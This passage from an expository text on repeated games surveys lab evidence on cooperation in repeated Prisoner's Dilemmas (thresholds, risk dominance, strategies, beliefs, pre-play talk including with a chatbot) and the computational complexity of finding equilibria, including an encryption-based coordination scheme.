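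In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó tested the threshold with two games whose payoffs differ only slightly. By the survey's figures, g is 1.17 in the first game and 0.83 in the second, so mutual cooperation can be sustained in equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.54 in the first and 0.45 in the second. At δ = 1/2, only the second game meets this condition, though players of the first can still take turns exploiting each other in equilibrium. There was more mutual cooperation in the second game, and some sign of turn-taking in the first. Dal Bó also found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games with a fixed number of rounds equal to the random games' expected length.

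### The risk of cooperating alone

The loss ℓ does not appear in the threshold, because in a cooperative equilibrium nobody cooperates with a defector. But in the experiments, people could not be sure that their partners would cooperate, and they cooperated less when ℓ was larger.

We can measure how much trust cooperation requires by supposing that each suspect has only two strategies. One is to always fink. The other, called *grim*, is to stay quiet until somebody finks and then fink for ever. Let p be the probability that her partner plays grim, and measure payoffs from the floor of 1. If she plays grim, she gets a total of 1/(1 − δ) from a grim partner and loses 1 once to a partner who always finks. If she always finks, she gets 2 once from a grim partner and nothing from the other kind. Grim is at least as good for her if

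p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p) ≥ 2p, or p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 1/2 she must be certain that her partner plays grim. At δ = 0.75 a probability of 1/3 is enough, and at δ = 0.9 it need only be 1/9. For other payoffs, the probability must be at least

(1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

If the required probability is 1/2 or less, cooperation is *risk-dominant*, which means that grim is a best reply to a partner equally likely to use either strategy. For the suspects, this requires δ to be at least 2/3.

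In the pooled data, 56 per cent of subjects started the seventh game by cooperating when cooperation was risk-dominant, compared with 16 per cent when it was not. By the fifteenth game the figures were 63 and 20 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperate about as often as in games played once.

Risk dominance is not enough for high cooperation either. People cooperate at high rates when the required probability is very low. Cooperation was risk-dominant in all three games with a continuation probability of 0.875. In the first, where g and ℓ were both 1/3, the required probability was only 5 per cent, and 86 per cent of subjects started the seventh game by cooperating. In the other two, the required probabilities were 29 and 35 per cent, and only about a third of subjects did so.

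Luck also affects whether subjects cooperate. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if their last partner had done so, even though they were usually facing someone new. They were also more likely to cooperate after a long game than after a short one. If a group begins near the point where cooperating is just worthwhile, a few early encounters may decide whether cooperation spreads.

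### Which strategies people use

It is difficult to infer strategies from choices, because two players who always cooperate never reveal how they would have responded to a defection. The usual method starts with a list of candidate strategies, assumes that each subject follows one of them with occasional mistakes, and finds the shares that make the observed choices most likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette report these estimates for an experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues with a continuation probability of 0.75:

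| | g = ℓ = 1 | g = ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 30% | 64% |
| Tit-for-tat | 40% | 15% |
| Grim | 21% | 7% |
| Defect first, then copy the partner | 9% | 14% |

The first column is the suspects' game. Against this mix of strategies, tit-for-tat averages 1.56 per round in the suspects' payoffs, grim 1.55 and always defecting 1.31. All of these are above the floor of 1, as the theorem requires, but the 30 per cent who always defected would have earned more by switching to either of the others. If the estimates are right, these subjects were not in equilibrium, though only 22 people played this version.

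Always defecting, grim and tit-for-tat together make up more than half of the strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments in the survey. Experiments in the survey that had subjects choose their strategies directly produced similar results. People support cooperation by punishing, as the theorems suppose, but the punishments are not always credible. Tit-for-tat is popular although it is subgame perfect only at special discount factors. Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, a player cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise. Patient players can use this strategy in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it is rare.

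The survey also found evidence that people cooperate mainly because they expect to gain from it later. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, subjects chose two actions, one to apply if the current round was the last and one to apply if it was not. They cooperated more when the game would go on, and few cooperated in the last round even if their partner did. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and altruism, gender or attitudes to risk in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium.

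### What people believe about their partners

Players may be out of equilibrium because they misjudge each other or because they respond badly to what they expect. To find out which, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked 302 people how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. They asked this in every round after the first few games. Some people played games of exactly eight rounds, while others played games that continued after each round with probability 7/8, which last eight rounds on average.

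In both groups, about 80 per cent cooperated in the first round. In the eight-round games, where the only equilibrium outcome is constant defection, cooperation fell below 20 per cent by the last round. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation in these games, subjects put the chance that their partner would cooperate again below 60 per cent, compared with over 95 per cent in the games with a random end. About half of the subjects in the eight-round games seem to have planned to cooperate until round 7 or 8 and then defect. They were slightly too optimistic about how long others would cooperate, which helps explain why cooperation broke down so slowly.

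In the games with a random end, people's beliefs were fairly accurate on average but differed widely. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that people who played grim believed 80 per cent of the others did too, while those who always defected expected everyone else to always defect. Most people's strategies were the best response to their own beliefs, or close to it. These differing beliefs can persist because players rarely see the histories that would distinguish one common strategy from another, so players need not converge on any single equilibrium.

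Uncertainty about partners does not explain everything. In the experiment in *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects knew they were playing against robots that would follow the grim strategy. Aoyagi and colleagues report that subjects still failed to reply as well as they could.

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, test a theory that does not assume equilibrium. A *level-1* player assumes that the others choose strategies at random and picks her best reply. A *level-2* player assumes that the others are at level 1 and picks her best reply to them. In the experiment, 394 students played 25 games with a continuation probability of 0.75, choosing one of ten strategies before each game. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many of the others would choose each strategy. Mutual defection paid 25, and mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, depending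 on the group. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in all three groups, but by the formula above, it was worthwhile only if the other player was at least 81, 27 or 16 per cent likely to cooperate, respectively.

Between the first and last games, the share of students who fitted only level 1 fell from 15 to 8 per cent, while the share who fitted only level 2 rose from 20 to 33 per cent. The theory also explains how behavior changes with the payoffs. After sorting students who fitted both levels into one or the other, Gill and Rosokha found that 84 per cent of level-2 players always defected in the first game when cooperation paid 32. When it paid 48, no level-2 player chose a strategy that began with defection. But about a third of the students fitted neither level, even though the classification allowed payoff losses of up to 11 or 12 per cent.

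### Talking before playing

Conversation affects cooperation more than most changes in payoffs do. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.8, most of them against an AI chatbot. People cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without conversation and in 84 per cent when they could exchange messages before the first round of each game. Letting them talk before every round added less than one percentage point. When they could talk before every round, people cooperated slightly more with the chatbot than with another person.

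The messages were free and non-binding. They did not change the payoffs, the continuation probability or what the players could see, so both cooperation and constant defection were still equilibria. Conversation helped the players settle on one of them. The chatbot was an unusually easy partner, since it almost always started by cooperating and rarely defected first. But Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2024 experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler in which talking before the game raised cooperation between people by 53 percentage points.

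People almost always kept promises to cooperate, but they carried out threats to punish only about half the time when their partner defected.

These experiments cannot test what the other folk theorems add to Friedman's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player's minmax payoff equals her payoff from mutual defection, so all the theorems support the same payoffs. A test would need a game like the one between the two firms, where only the threat of a mutual price war can hold the follower to the agreement that favors the leader.

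### Finding an equilibrium

Grim is easy to think of, but in larger games even finding an equilibrium can be hard, and players can hardly follow strategies that nobody can work out. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that linear programming finds maximin strategies efficiently in finite two-player games. But as of August 2026 they know of no method guaranteed to find a mixed equilibrium in time that grows only as a power of the game's size, computer scientists' standard for a fast method.

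Repetition makes the two-player problem easier. In 2005 Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a fast method for finding an equilibrium of an endless two-player game whose players care about long-run averages. It relies on the folk theorem. Osborne's game shows the main steps, with payoffs (6, 0), (0, 6), (3, 2) and (6, 0):

1. Linear programming gives the two floors, 4 for her and 1.5 for him, along with the strategies that hold each player there.
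2. The next step is to look for a feasible profile above both floors. If there is one, some mixture of just two outcomes is also above both, so it is enough to check the outcomes in pairs. Playing T and L in seven rounds out of ten, and T and R in the other three, gives 4.2 and 1.8.
3. The players follow this cycle, and if either departs from it, the other uses the strategy from the first step for ever.

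Nobody has to compute the stage game's equilibrium, and both players earn more than they would at that equilibrium. Littman and Stone's method also covers games in which no profile gives both players more than their maximin payoffs.

With three players, even the first step, computing the minmax payoffs, is difficult. When there is one punisher, the victim's payoff is linear in the punisher's probabilities, so linear programming can solve the problem. When two punishers randomise independently, the probability of each pair of actions is the product of two unknowns, like the xy in the duenna's payoff, and linear programming no longer works. In 2010 Christian Borgs and colleagues proved that computing minmax payoffs in three-player games is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

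They also proved that finding an equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is as hard as finding one of a two-player game played once. We can see why by adding a third player to any two-player game. The newcomer names one of the original players and an alternative action. The named player then pays the newcomer the amount that switching to that action would have gained. If the gain is negative, the newcomer pays the named player. The other original player gets nothing.

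An original player can always expect at least 0 by playing a best reply to the other, because then no alternative would give her more. The newcomer can also expect at least 0, by naming an original player's best alternative. Since the three payoffs add up to 0, everyone gets exactly 0 from each round on in every equilibrium of the repeated game. But if the original players were not in equilibrium in some round, the newcomer could get more than 0 in that round and still secure at least 0 afterwards. So they must play an equilibrium of the original game in every round, and anyone who finds an equilibrium of the repeated game has also found one of the original game. The folk theorem doesn't make an equilibrium easier to find here, because no profile gives all three players more than 0.

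Halpern, Pass and Seeman replied in 2013 in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*. They assume that players can remember what has happened but can only do calculations that take a reasonable time, and that secure public-key encryption exists. With this kind of encryption, anyone can use a published key to write a message that only the key's owner can read.

The two lovers could use public-key encryption against the duenna even if she sees everything they do. Suppose they agree that going to the bridge stands for 0 and going to the cottage for 1. Over many days, the first lover spells out a public key by going to one place or the other, and the second spells out an encrypted random number in the same way. Both lovers now know the number. They feed it into a procedure that turns a short random number into a long sequence of choices that look like coin tosses. From then on they both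 follow the sequence, so each day they choose the same place as each other. The duenna has seen all the messages but cannot decrypt the number in time to use it.

The lovers then act as a single opponent, so linear programming can find their punishment. Halpern, Pass and Seeman use this approach to compute approximate equilibria quickly when the number of players is fixed, including a version of subgame perfection for players with limited computing power. With this method, the duenna is sure of 3/4 only if she can work out the probabilities of the lovers' next choices from what she has seen. Given unlimited time, she could do so by trying every possible key. If she can't, patient lovers can hold her close to 1/2, her correlated minmax payoff.
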